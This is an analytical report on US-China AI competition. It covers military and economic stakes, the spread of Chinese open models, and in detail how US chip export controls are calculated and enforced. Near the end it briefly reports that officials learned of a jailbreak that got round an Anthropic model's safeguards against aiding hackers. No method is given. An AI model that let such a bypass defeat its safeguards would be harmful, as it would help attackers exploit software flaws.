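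Critics of the race conclude instead that adoption will matter more than invention. CNAS (2025) argued that the first country to develop the most advanced models will not necessarily gain a lasting military advantage. Andrew Lohn, in the CSET report *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, thinks that winning the AI race does not guarantee a military benefit without a theory of how AI leads to victory. Goldman and Grossman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, want armed forces to compete at every stage of collecting data, building models and fitting them into military systems, while disrupting the enemy's attempts to do so. Paul Scharre, a specialist in military AI, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI accounts for only about 1 per cent of the US defence budget. He called the contest an "adoption competition", though he expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption in cyber operations.

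For most of the tasks that armed forces now give to AI, the evidence favours the adoption argument. China already has models good enough for these tasks, and chip controls cannot take those models away. Cyber operations are an exception, and self-improving AI might become a larger one. For other tasks, cutting American adoption times by a year would help American forces as much as adding a year to China's lag, and Washington could do it without Dutch cooperation on export controls.

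## The economic stakes of a Chinese lead in AI

People who doubt that a short lead in AI can decide a war may still want to deny China chips for the sake of the American economy. A Chinese economic lead could mean having the best models, selling the most AI to the rest of the world, or making the best use of AI at home. A country can lead in one of these without leading in the others, and the United States would lose something different in each case.

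### What the United States would lose

If China had the best models, American laboratories would lose customers who pay extra for the best, and American companies and scientists might wait months for tools that their Chinese competitors already had. Beijing could also withhold its models from foreigners, as Washington briefly did in the summer of 2026 when it suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 on national security grounds.

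So far, most businesses have not been willing to pay much extra for the best model. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports figures from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending on AI. Fable 5, then widely thought to be the most advanced model on the market, made up only 6 per cent of the tokens these businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 per cent of their spending there. Ramp's economist concluded that businesses do not pay a premium when a cheaper model is good enough. Sales are a poor guide to a model's value in research, though, because one discovery can be worth more than millions of routine queries.

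If China sold most of the world's AI, the United States would lose export income and some of the profits that pay for the next generation of chips and models. The size of the loss would depend on what China sold. The chipmaker Nvidia had revenue of $96 billion in a single quarter of 2026, while the Chinese model developer DeepSeek took in $70.7 million in the first seven months of that year and made a loss. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computers usually pays the developer nothing. American companies that use free Chinese models save money, which offsets part of what American AI laboratories lose.

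If China made better use of AI at home, Americans would not necessarily become poorer. They might benefit from cheaper Chinese goods, although American manufacturers would face harder competition. America would mainly lose relative economic weight, which affects how much each country can spend on defence and research. If AI added one percentage point a year more to Chinese growth than to American growth, and the two economies otherwise grew equally fast, China's economy would go from about two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates today to 74 per cent after ten years and 81 per cent after twenty. That change would be serious, but it would take far longer than the few months that now separate the two countries' best models.

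### China's plan for wide use

Chinese policymakers care most about using AI throughout their own economy, according to Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution who testified before the House Select Committee on China in April 2026. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, describes a "full-stack" approach, in which China develops everything from chips and data centres to models and applications. He says the government wants to speed up a wide range of industries and services rather than reach artificial general intelligence first. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about reaching artificial general intelligence.

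According to Chan, China is running "several different AI races": to make models cheaper to run, to get more people using them, and to build AI into machines such as robots and cars. It does this partly out of necessity, because Chinese laboratories have fewer chips and less capital than American ones. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the model's parameters to produce each token. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time, which cuts the arithmetic per token to about an eighteenth of what using all of them would require. Such techniques help explain why Chinese companies can charge so little.

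The State Council of China's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) launched "AI Plus", the country's main programme for spreading AI at home, in August 2025. It promotes the use of AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan calls for smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). These targets are a poor guide to productivity, because China might get a long way toward them as people replace their old phones, without its factories working any better. A related plan for manufacturing, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, is more concrete, since it has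 officials select 1,000 companies as benchmarks for the rest.

Chan compares Chinese and American investment with figures that cover different periods. The last column of this table converts them to a common basis.

| Company | Amount | Period | Average per company per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than $53 billion | Three years (planned) | About $18 billion |
| Microsoft | About $80 billion | 2025 | About $80 billion |
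| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $650 billion | 2026 (planned) | About $163 billion |

On this basis, each of the four American companies plans to spend, on average, about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. The comparison leaves out other Chinese companies and the Chinese state, which has set up a $138 billion venture capital fund whose priorities include robotics and AI. Even so, the American lead in spending is very large, and Chan says it would be decisive if everything depended on compute and the race to general intelligence.

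China has greater advantages outside the data centre. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American AI companies warn of an electricity shortage. The Chinese company Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots that year. Chan considers Waymo and Tesla the world leaders in self-driving cars and rates American robotics models among the best, but thinks American companies may struggle to make robots in comparable numbers.

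### Does spreading a technology matter more than inventing it?

China's emphasis on wide use makes sense if Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is right about how great powers rise. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which many industries can use. The country that spreads such a technology most widely grows fastest over the long run, as Wellisz (2024) explains in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund. To do this, a country needs many competent engineers more than a few brilliant inventors. The usual theory, by contrast, is that a country gets ahead by dominating a new industry and collecting most of the profits before others catch up.

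Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions:

- **Britain, from the late eighteenth century.** France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and adapt iron machinery, so mechanisation spread further there.
- **The United States, from about 1870.** Germany led in the new chemical industry. American manufacturers made wider use of machine tools and interchangeable parts, helped by a broad system of engineering education, and the United States became the leading economic power.
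- **The United States and Japan, in the late twentieth century.** Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and important kinds of memory chip, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, and Ding credits the wider American use of computers, which universities supported by training many more software engineers.

These cases are good evidence that an early lead in a glamorous industry is not enough. They are weaker evidence that diffusion was the main cause of success, because there are only three of them and the countries differed in many other ways. Japan's property crash and ageing population, for example, also held it back.

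A country that uses AI widely can gain more from it than a country with better models. The gain is roughly the share of a country's work that uses AI multiplied by the increase in productivity in that work. If 20 per cent of American work used AI and became 25 per cent more productive, total output would rise by 5 per cent. If 40 per cent of Chinese work used a poorer model and became 20 per cent more productive, China's output would rise by 8 per cent.

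The theory does not necessarily favour China. According to Lawfare's introduction to an interview, Ding argued in a 2023 paper that China is much worse at diffusion than most accounts suggest. AI Plus could equally mean that Beijing has solved this problem or that it has only recognised it.

The main objection to applying Ding's theory to AI is that AI, unlike electricity, can now do some research itself. If AI speeds up its own development, the leading country's models might improve faster than the rival country can spread older ones. In the example above, if better models doubled the improvement in each American task to 50 per cent, American output would rise by 10 per cent, more than China's. AI might also speed up adoption by writing the software that connects it to a company's systems and by training staff. And a laboratory whose model makes valuable discoveries has a reason to keep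 the model for itself, whereas the makers of dynamos and computers mostly profited by selling them.

Ding's supporters can reply that a new drug still needs trials and a new production process still needs a factory. Foreign companies can copy many discoveries once a product is on sale. The objection to Ding is strongest for software, where a discovery can become a product almost immediately. It is weaker for manufacturing and health care, which are much larger parts of the economy, unless AI learns to run laboratories and build factories quickly. So the economic case for denial, like the military one, becomes much stronger if AI can improve itself without much human help.

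### How widely people use Chinese models

Chinese companies have already taken the lead in open-weight models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Total downloads of Chinese models passed those of American models in the summer of 2025 and reached 1.15 billion by March 2026, against 723 million for American models. By February 2026, 70 per cent of new models adapted from existing ones had a Chinese base.

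Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for most of this. Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models during 2026 up to mid-August, compared with 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) by CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body. Alibaba's own total is more than 3 billion. Rai reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) that Qwen reached this figure in six months, while CCPIT calls it a cumulative total across all platforms. CCPIT's version fits better with Lambert and Brand's count, which had reached only 942 million by March after more than two years.

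Download counts are a poor measure of use. Automated software tests can download the same small model thousands of times, while a company may download a model once and use it to serve millions of customers. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models.

OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models, measures use by counting tokens. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* reports that it handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026. Six of the top nine models were Chinese and handled 111 trillion tokens, while the other three were American and handled 19 trillion. A year earlier, the weekly total was about 7 trillion, and only one of the top nine models was Chinese. American companies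 have also adopted Chinese models. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese models received 4.5 per cent of token traffic in the first half of 2025, but more than 30 per cent of American companies' tokens in every week from 8 February 2026. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* later put that share at about 60 per cent.

These figures overstate China's share of the whole market. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, and it does not count tokens that customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. China's share of tokens is also larger than its share of spending. An OpenRouter analyst told CNBC that open Chinese models were 60 to 90 per cent cheaper than the top American ones. At those discounts, Chinese models handling 60 per cent of the tokens would receive only about 13 to 38 per cent of the spending. Among Ramp's customers in July, Anthropic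 had a market share of 43.5 per cent and OpenAI 39.7 per cent, and both were still growing. Only 6.1 per cent of the businesses that spent money on AI paid for a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5 per cent in January.

American companies also earn some of the money that customers spend on Chinese models. Many American startups use these models through hosting companies that keep the data in the United States, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). In August the Chinese company Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 per cent of the revenue from hosting its Kimi K3 model, which would leave the American companies at least 70 per cent.

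### Adoption in the two countries

China had 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, or 42.8 per cent of its population, according to a government-backed survey reported by the state-run news site Huanqiu. That was about two and a half times as many as a year earlier. Ramp's figures for the United States cover paying businesses, so they cannot be compared with the Chinese count of individuals. Neither source measures how much AI improves people's work, since a student who asks a chatbot one question and a factory that reorganises production around AI would each count as one user.

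Chan credits American startups and established companies with driving adoption at home, so the United States is using AI as well as inventing it. Chip controls can also slow adoption in China, because running a model takes compute. The effect is weaker for small, efficient models, which are enough for many everyday jobs. If Ding is right that widespread adoption matters most, the controls would help the American economy more by making AI expensive to run across China than by keeping China's best model a few months behind.

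### Are foreign customers locked in?

The argument for acting quickly is that foreign countries that adopt Chinese AI will find it hard to switch away from it. Rai describes how this could happen with Qwen, as more developers use the model and build versions of it that attract more users. Alibaba also offers Qwen through its cloud service in Southeast Asia and Africa, so customers who come for the model may buy storage and computing power too. The Trump administration's programme for exporting packages of American AI is based on similar reasoning, as is Nvidia's hope of keeping Chinese customers dependent on its chips.

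How strong the lock-in is depends on what the customer has bought.

| What the customer uses | What changing supplier involves |
|---|---|
| A model rented over the internet | Connecting to the new model, adjusting instructions and testing the results |
| An open-weight model adapted to the customer's work | Repeating the adaptation on another model, usually with the same data |
| Rented chips | Moving data and, if the new chips are of a different kind, adapting software |
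| A data centre with its own chips | Buying new hardware, rewriting some software and retraining engineers |

Companies that rent AI models can easily switch between them. Developers who use OpenRouter can change models without rewriting their application, as Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* points out, and DeepSeek's service accepts requests in much the same format as OpenAI's. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, which its chief executive says saves millions. An analyst quoted in Fortune's *Businesses turn to cheaper Chinese AI models* (2026) calls it very plausible that a company could use a cheap open model for one task and Claude for another. China has gained customers such as Lindy partly because switching is easy, and it could lose them for the same reason.

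Meta's experience shows how quickly that can happen. Its Llama models handled 37.4 per cent of the open-model tokens in OpenRouter's monthly top ten in January 2025, but a year later none of them was in the top ten. Adapted models last longer. Llama still had 11 per cent of new adaptations in February 2026, down from 44 per cent in August 2024, despite few new releases. But companies do leave models they have invested in adapting. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, had customised closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before it built its latest model on Kimi K3. Thomson Reuters has moved document-review work from Claude to a model based on Qwen.

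An open-weight model also gives its developer little power over existing users. Beijing cannot switch off a copy that runs in Jakarta, although it could stop Chinese companies from releasing later versions. A foreign company that rents a closed American model has more reason to worry about losing access, especially after the suspension of Fable 5. Strong American open models would ease that worry. Chan had already suggested in April that Washington consider offering American laboratories incentives to release such models, arguing that the scarcity of American open models gives China an important way to spread its AI abroad. These incentives would address the competition for developers more directly than denying China chips would.

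Lock-in is a more serious concern with chips. Data centre owners expect to use their chips for several years, and engineers write and tune much of their software for a particular kind of chip. Many customers have stayed with Nvidia because their software is built on CUDA, its programming platform. Huawei has made its latest chips more compatible with CUDA, which makes it easier for developers to leave Nvidia but could also make it easier for them to return.

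Chinese models can run on either country's chips, so a foreign company that adopts Qwen may well run it on Nvidia's processors. This could change if Chinese laboratories tune their models for Huawei's chips first, and Chan sees them moving toward a closed system that excludes American technology. For now, China makes too few advanced chips to sell many abroad, which gives Washington time to compete for foreign data centres. But it needs to win them before they are built, because a customer who has filled one with Huawei's chips will be slow to replace them.

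## How the chip controls work: thresholds, licences and reach abroad

BIS has to write rules that an exporter can apply to a particular chip, so its basic test is a calculation that anyone can do from the manufacturer's specification sheet. Since 2023 it has added tests for who owns the buyer, how many chips go to China and whom a foreign data centre serves.

### Scoring a chip

The calculation gives a chip's total processing performance (TPP), the US rules' measure of its power:

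TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

"MacTOPS" is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can do each second. These steps make up almost all of a language model's computation. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the figure on the specification sheet. The bit length is how many binary digits the chip uses for each number it handles. Many chips do twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long, and multiplying by the bit length cancels this out. If a chip scores differently in different number formats, the highest score counts.

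Nvidia's H100 does 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. BIS does not use the 3,958 trillion often given in Nvidia's sales material, a figure that assumes the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero.

A second measure, performance density, is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with roughly 16-nanometre or later technology. The H100 has 814 square millimetres of this silicon, so its performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4. A data-centre chip falls under entry 3A090 of the control list if it meets any row of this table.

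| TPP | Performance density | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a, the stronger chips |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | 3A090.b, the weaker chips |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | 3A090.b |

In 2023, BIS created a procedure that lets exporters of chips in the weaker group give advance notice of a sale instead of applying for a licence. The entry does not cover chips with a TPP below 4,800 that the maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as those in most gaming computers.

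The density test is meant to stop buyers from getting round a limit on TPP by joining several small, efficient chips together. It makes weak chips expensive to produce. A data-centre chip with a TPP just under 2,400 falls outside both groups only if its density is below 3.2, so it needs at least 2,400 ÷ 3.2 = 750 square millimetres of silicon. An H100 uses only slightly more silicon and has more than six times the performance.

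The table below applies the formulas to Nvidia's published figures. Nvidia does not give an exact area for the B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, so the density in that row assumes two pieces of silicon of about 800 square millimetres each.

| Chip | Eight-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Treatment of a sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
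| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Below every threshold, but BIS required a licence by letter in 2025 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | Case by case, if the exporter meets the 2026 conditions |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Case by case, on the same conditions |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | About 22.5 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The H100 and H200 have the same score because they contain the same processor. The H200 has more and faster memory, which neither formula includes.

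### The H800 and the 2023 revision

The first version of the rule, in October 2022, had a different weakness. BIS controlled a chip only if it both scored at least 4,800 on essentially the same scale and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, so the rule did not cover a chip that fell below either threshold. The speed condition had a technical rationale, since slow links leave the chips in a training run waiting for one another's results.

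A chip had to fall short of only one of the conditions to avoid the licence requirement. Nvidia's H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other chips. For China, Nvidia made the H800, which had the same total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832 but a link speed of 400 gigabytes a second. This made it legal to sell without a licence, and Chinese companies bought it in large numbers. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis of R1, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers reduced the slowdown from the slower links by reserving part of each chip to manage the traffic between chips.

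In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the condition on link speed and added the density test. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more then needed a licence, including the H800, which was far above that threshold. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), a law firm's summary, dates the change to 17 November and cites press reports that BIS would revise the rules at least once a year.

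Nvidia responded with the H20, whose total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 threshold and whose performance density of 2.9 is just under 3.2. To meet the new rule, Nvidia had to cut computing power by 85 per cent from the H100's level, a much larger cut than the old rule had required. But it kept the fast links between chips and gave the H20 faster memory than the H100's.

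Memory speed limits how fast a chip can run a model. To run a model with 50 billion parameters of one byte each for one user at a time, a chip must read 50 gigabytes per token. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most 80 tokens a second. The H100 can produce at most 67, although it has more than six times the H20's TPP. When a chip serves many users at once, it can use each reading of the parameters for several of them, and the H100's faster arithmetic puts it ahead. Still, TPP is a better guide to a chip's value for training models than for running them. BIS imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025 through a letter to Nvidia that referred to memory bandwidth and link speed.

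### Memory, machines and foundries

A country that cannot buy AI chips might make its own, so BIS also controls what a chip factory needs. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory to the list that December. It covers memory stacks whose bandwidth, divided by their area, exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack moves 819 gigabytes a second over about 120 square millimetres, which gives nearly 7. BIS set the limit low enough to cover every kind of high-bandwidth memory then in production. The control applies to memory sold separately. When the memory is packaged with a processor, BIS normally judges the finished chip by the processor's score, so a Chinese company could obtain an H20 containing the kind of memory that Huawei could not buy for its Ascend chips.

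BIS controls chipmaking machines according to what they can do and which factory they are going to. Its control list includes certain tools for lithography, for depositing thin layers and for etching them away. An exporter needs a licence to send even ordinary equipment to a Chinese plant if it knows that the plant makes "advanced-node" chips. For processors, that means the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better, while the two main kinds of memory have separate tests. American citizens and residents also need a licence to help such a plant, even if everything they work with is foreign.

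A toolmaker must therefore find out what its customer produces. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, notes that the December 2024 rule added eight "red flags" to help exporters spot suspicious orders. The rule also created an exception for limited sales to certain less advanced plants. Restricting sales according to what each plant makes lets American companies keep some of their Chinese business, but a plant that makes older chips can later try to make better ones, and the seller may not find out.

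Foundries outside China pose the opposite problem, because a company that orders chips from TSMC could be a front for Huawei. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip for data centres unless they can show otherwise. When BIS (2026) summarised the rule in April, they could do so in three ways: through a BIS-approved designer, a BIS-approved packaging company, or an "authorized" designer that met set criteria. For some chips, the number of transistors determines the outcome. The usual limit is 30 billion, well above the count for a phone's processor and well below the H100's 80 billion.

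The November 2026 rule narrows these options for designers in any place to which AI chip exports require a licence. These places now include Singapore and Malaysia, so an honest designer there may have to seek approval for a product unrelated to AI.

### Reaching goods and companies abroad

For an AI chip made abroad, the foreign direct product rule is a test in three steps:

1. The product must be of a listed type, such as a chip under entry 3A090.
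2. Its maker must have used certain American technology or software, or a factory whose essential equipment derives from American technology.
3. The product must be going to a destination or buyer that the rule covers.

If all three conditions are met, the seller needs an American licence, just as if the chip were being exported from the United States. TSMC depends on American etching, deposition and inspection tools, so almost any advanced chip meets the second condition. In December 2024 BIS extended this method to chipmaking machines. A foreign machine can now meet the second condition just by containing a chip made with American technology, as nearly every modern machine does. BIS exempted machines from a number of countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own, but not machines from South Korea or Taiwan.

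The licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers of AI chips extends to their foreign subsidiaries, but the Entity List has traditionally not covered the subsidiaries of the organisations it names. A listed company could set up a subsidiary under a new name and keep buying until BIS noticed.

BIS tried to end this in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, under which any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed entities would automatically face the same restrictions (Federal Register, 2025). BIS would add up the stakes of several listed owners, so holdings of 30 and 25 per cent would be enough. After about six weeks, on 10 November 2025, BIS suspended the rule for a year, and estimated that the suspension would spare companies 245 licence applications.

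The Affiliates Rule is still not in force. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Digitimes' *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) connects the delay with the trade truce between the two governments. For AI chips, a subsidiary with a Chinese parent needs a licence whether or not the parent is on the list, so the delay matters more for chipmaking tools and other goods that do not have such a rule.

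The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the most ambitious attempt to control chips abroad, set different terms for different countries. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy with few limits. Licence applications for countries under a US arms embargo, including China, faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries had a national ceiling of 790 million TPP over three years, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP each, although data-centre companies that met security standards could obtain more. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying places willing to accept safeguards.

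The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters would have had to comply with most of it. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and allied governments had protested. The ceilings would have made it hard to gather a very large stock of chips in a country such as Malaysia for Chinese customers to rent. They would also have limited sales to many buyers with no connection to China, and friendly governments would have seen that Washington ranked them second.

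### The January 2026 rule on the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security changed its licence review policy in January 2026 and based the new limits on particular products. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both conditions, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X narrowly meets the first, since its published speed of about 2,615 trillion eight-bit operations a second gives a TPP of about 20,920. The B200 fails both. The memory limit also closes the gap in the older formulas that had allowed H20 exports.

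The exporter must also meet several other conditions:

- **Availability.** The chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from them.
- **Volume.** Exports of the product to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what American customers have received for use in the United States since it went on sale.
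- **Testing.** An independent laboratory based in the United States must test a sample from every shipment there, to confirm that the chips match their description.
- **Customers.** The buyer must not be a military or intelligence user, and must describe its physical security and how it screens anyone who will use the chips remotely. The exporter must give BIS a list of remote users in China and seven other places, or with parent companies there.

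The 50 per cent volume cap is looser than it sounds because it counts all American sales since the product's launch. If American customers have received two million H200s, Nvidia may send one million to China, even if Americans have since moved on to newer chips. A chip made only for China, like the H800, would have no American sales, so its cap would be zero. BIS has in effect stopped Nvidia from designing another chip to fit just under the technical limits, at least by this route.

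The testing requirement guards against the kind of mislabelled shipment that Toshiba Machine got past Japanese officials. The military restriction, however, depends on who uses the chips in China, which a US laboratory cannot establish by confirming that a shipment contains H200s. For that, BIS must rely on the Chinese buyer's account of its own customers and on whatever checks China permits.

The policy covers only exports from the United States. Shipping a chip directly from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial, so Nvidia must bring H200s to America first. The same presumption applies if a Chinese company wants to put its own H200s in a data centre outside China. Alibaba therefore has a better chance of a licence for chips in Hangzhou than for the same chips in Kuala Lumpur, although American officials could inspect them far more easily in Malaysia. BIS did not explain this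 difference in the rule.

A little-noticed condition also restricts models trained on rented H200s. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customer will pass on parameters trained with them to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this stops a Chinese laboratory from releasing an open-weight model trained on rented H200s, since anyone might download it. Enforcing the condition against such a laboratory would be very difficult.

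### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could usually rent one abroad. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS decided that providing computing power over a network was a service, which the export regulations did not cover. BIS repeated this view in 2014, when hardly anyone was renting thousands of chips to train a language model.

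BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to the supply of chips and does not declare that renting them out is an export. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company that is based, or has its ultimate parent, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. "Knowledge" in the export regulations includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect itself by asking no questions. BIS reviews applications case by case.

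A volume is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP. For H200s, the sum is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore give Chinese companies access to up to 757 H200s or 333 B200s without this licence. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had an aggregate TPP of about 32 million, so a foreign data centre would now need a licence to rent a similar cluster to a Chinese company.

The limit still allows serious training. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3. On 757 H200s, which do arithmetic as fast as H800s, the same training would take about five months, compared with less than two on DeepSeek's own cluster. But two years after V3's release, such a model is far behind the frontier, and a laboratory learns slowly when each attempt takes five months.

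A customer might try to stay under the limit by renting 700 chips at each of several sites. Morrison Foerster explains that operators must therefore count "linked data centers" together, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. This should work fairly well against large training runs, in which the chips have to exchange results continually. It is less effective when a company only wants to run a finished model. Each site can hold its own copy and answer its own users, so the company may not need to link them.

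The rule also applies when a data centre changes customers. An operator in Indonesia that bought chips for local banks needs a licence before giving a Chinese laboratory access above the limit. No chip moves, but the regulations treat a new use within the same country as a transfer. Chips in American data centres appear to fall outside this control because it covers only exports and transfers abroad.

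BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos, posts or products that an app shows its users, because it judged that they do not pose the same security threat. The exemption spares foreign data centres that serve Chinese shopping and social media companies. It could also be hard to enforce, because the same chips can recommend videos and train language models, and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, does both.

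The second part of the November rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies based in the United States, or with an American parent, are exempt if the exporter files reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also restored earlier licence requirements for other groups of countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under US export rules.

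Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". Applying by the deadline is not enough, so a slow review by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could cut off a customer whom the agency would have approved. In May, BIS had told legitimate data-centre operators that they need not stop using their chips "until further notice". Morrison Foerster considers some of the November rule's claims about the legality of such earlier arrangements "contestable". Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment, and the firm expects the 12,000,000 limit and the method of adding up sites to be among the main subjects.

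### Controls on the models themselves

The United States has also tried twice to control models directly. The AI Diffusion Rule created a category, 4E091, for the parameters of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about seventeen times the computation used to train the 100-billion-parameter model in the example at the start of this subject. The category did not cover models whose developers had already published their parameters. BIS removed it in November 2026.

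Five months before that, Commerce had restricted by letter two models that Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards and went to fewer customers. The law firm calls the restriction the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

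On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's report of the letter, adds that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had about 90 minutes to comply. It switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

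Lutnick's stated fear was that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern might use the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details, but that it understood officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping hackers. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration, which found a few minor, known software flaws, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the risk. But if it was right about the other models, withdrawing only its own would have done little to stop a foreign intelligence service.

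The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets BIS tell one company in confidence that a certain transaction now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines in detail the legal question raised by its use here. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. An employee who can copy a model's parameters has probably received the technology, but a customer only sends questions and gets answers, without seeing the parameters or the code.

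Commerce could reply that a model's answers reveal something about the model, because a rival can use them for distillation. The essay argues that this reply is weak. BIS has held that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. The regulations also exclude finished software, unlike source code, from the definition of a deemed export, although a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the finished software. Commerce's own earlier opinions created a further difficulty for customers abroad. They held that foreigners who used software on an American server without downloading it had not received an export.

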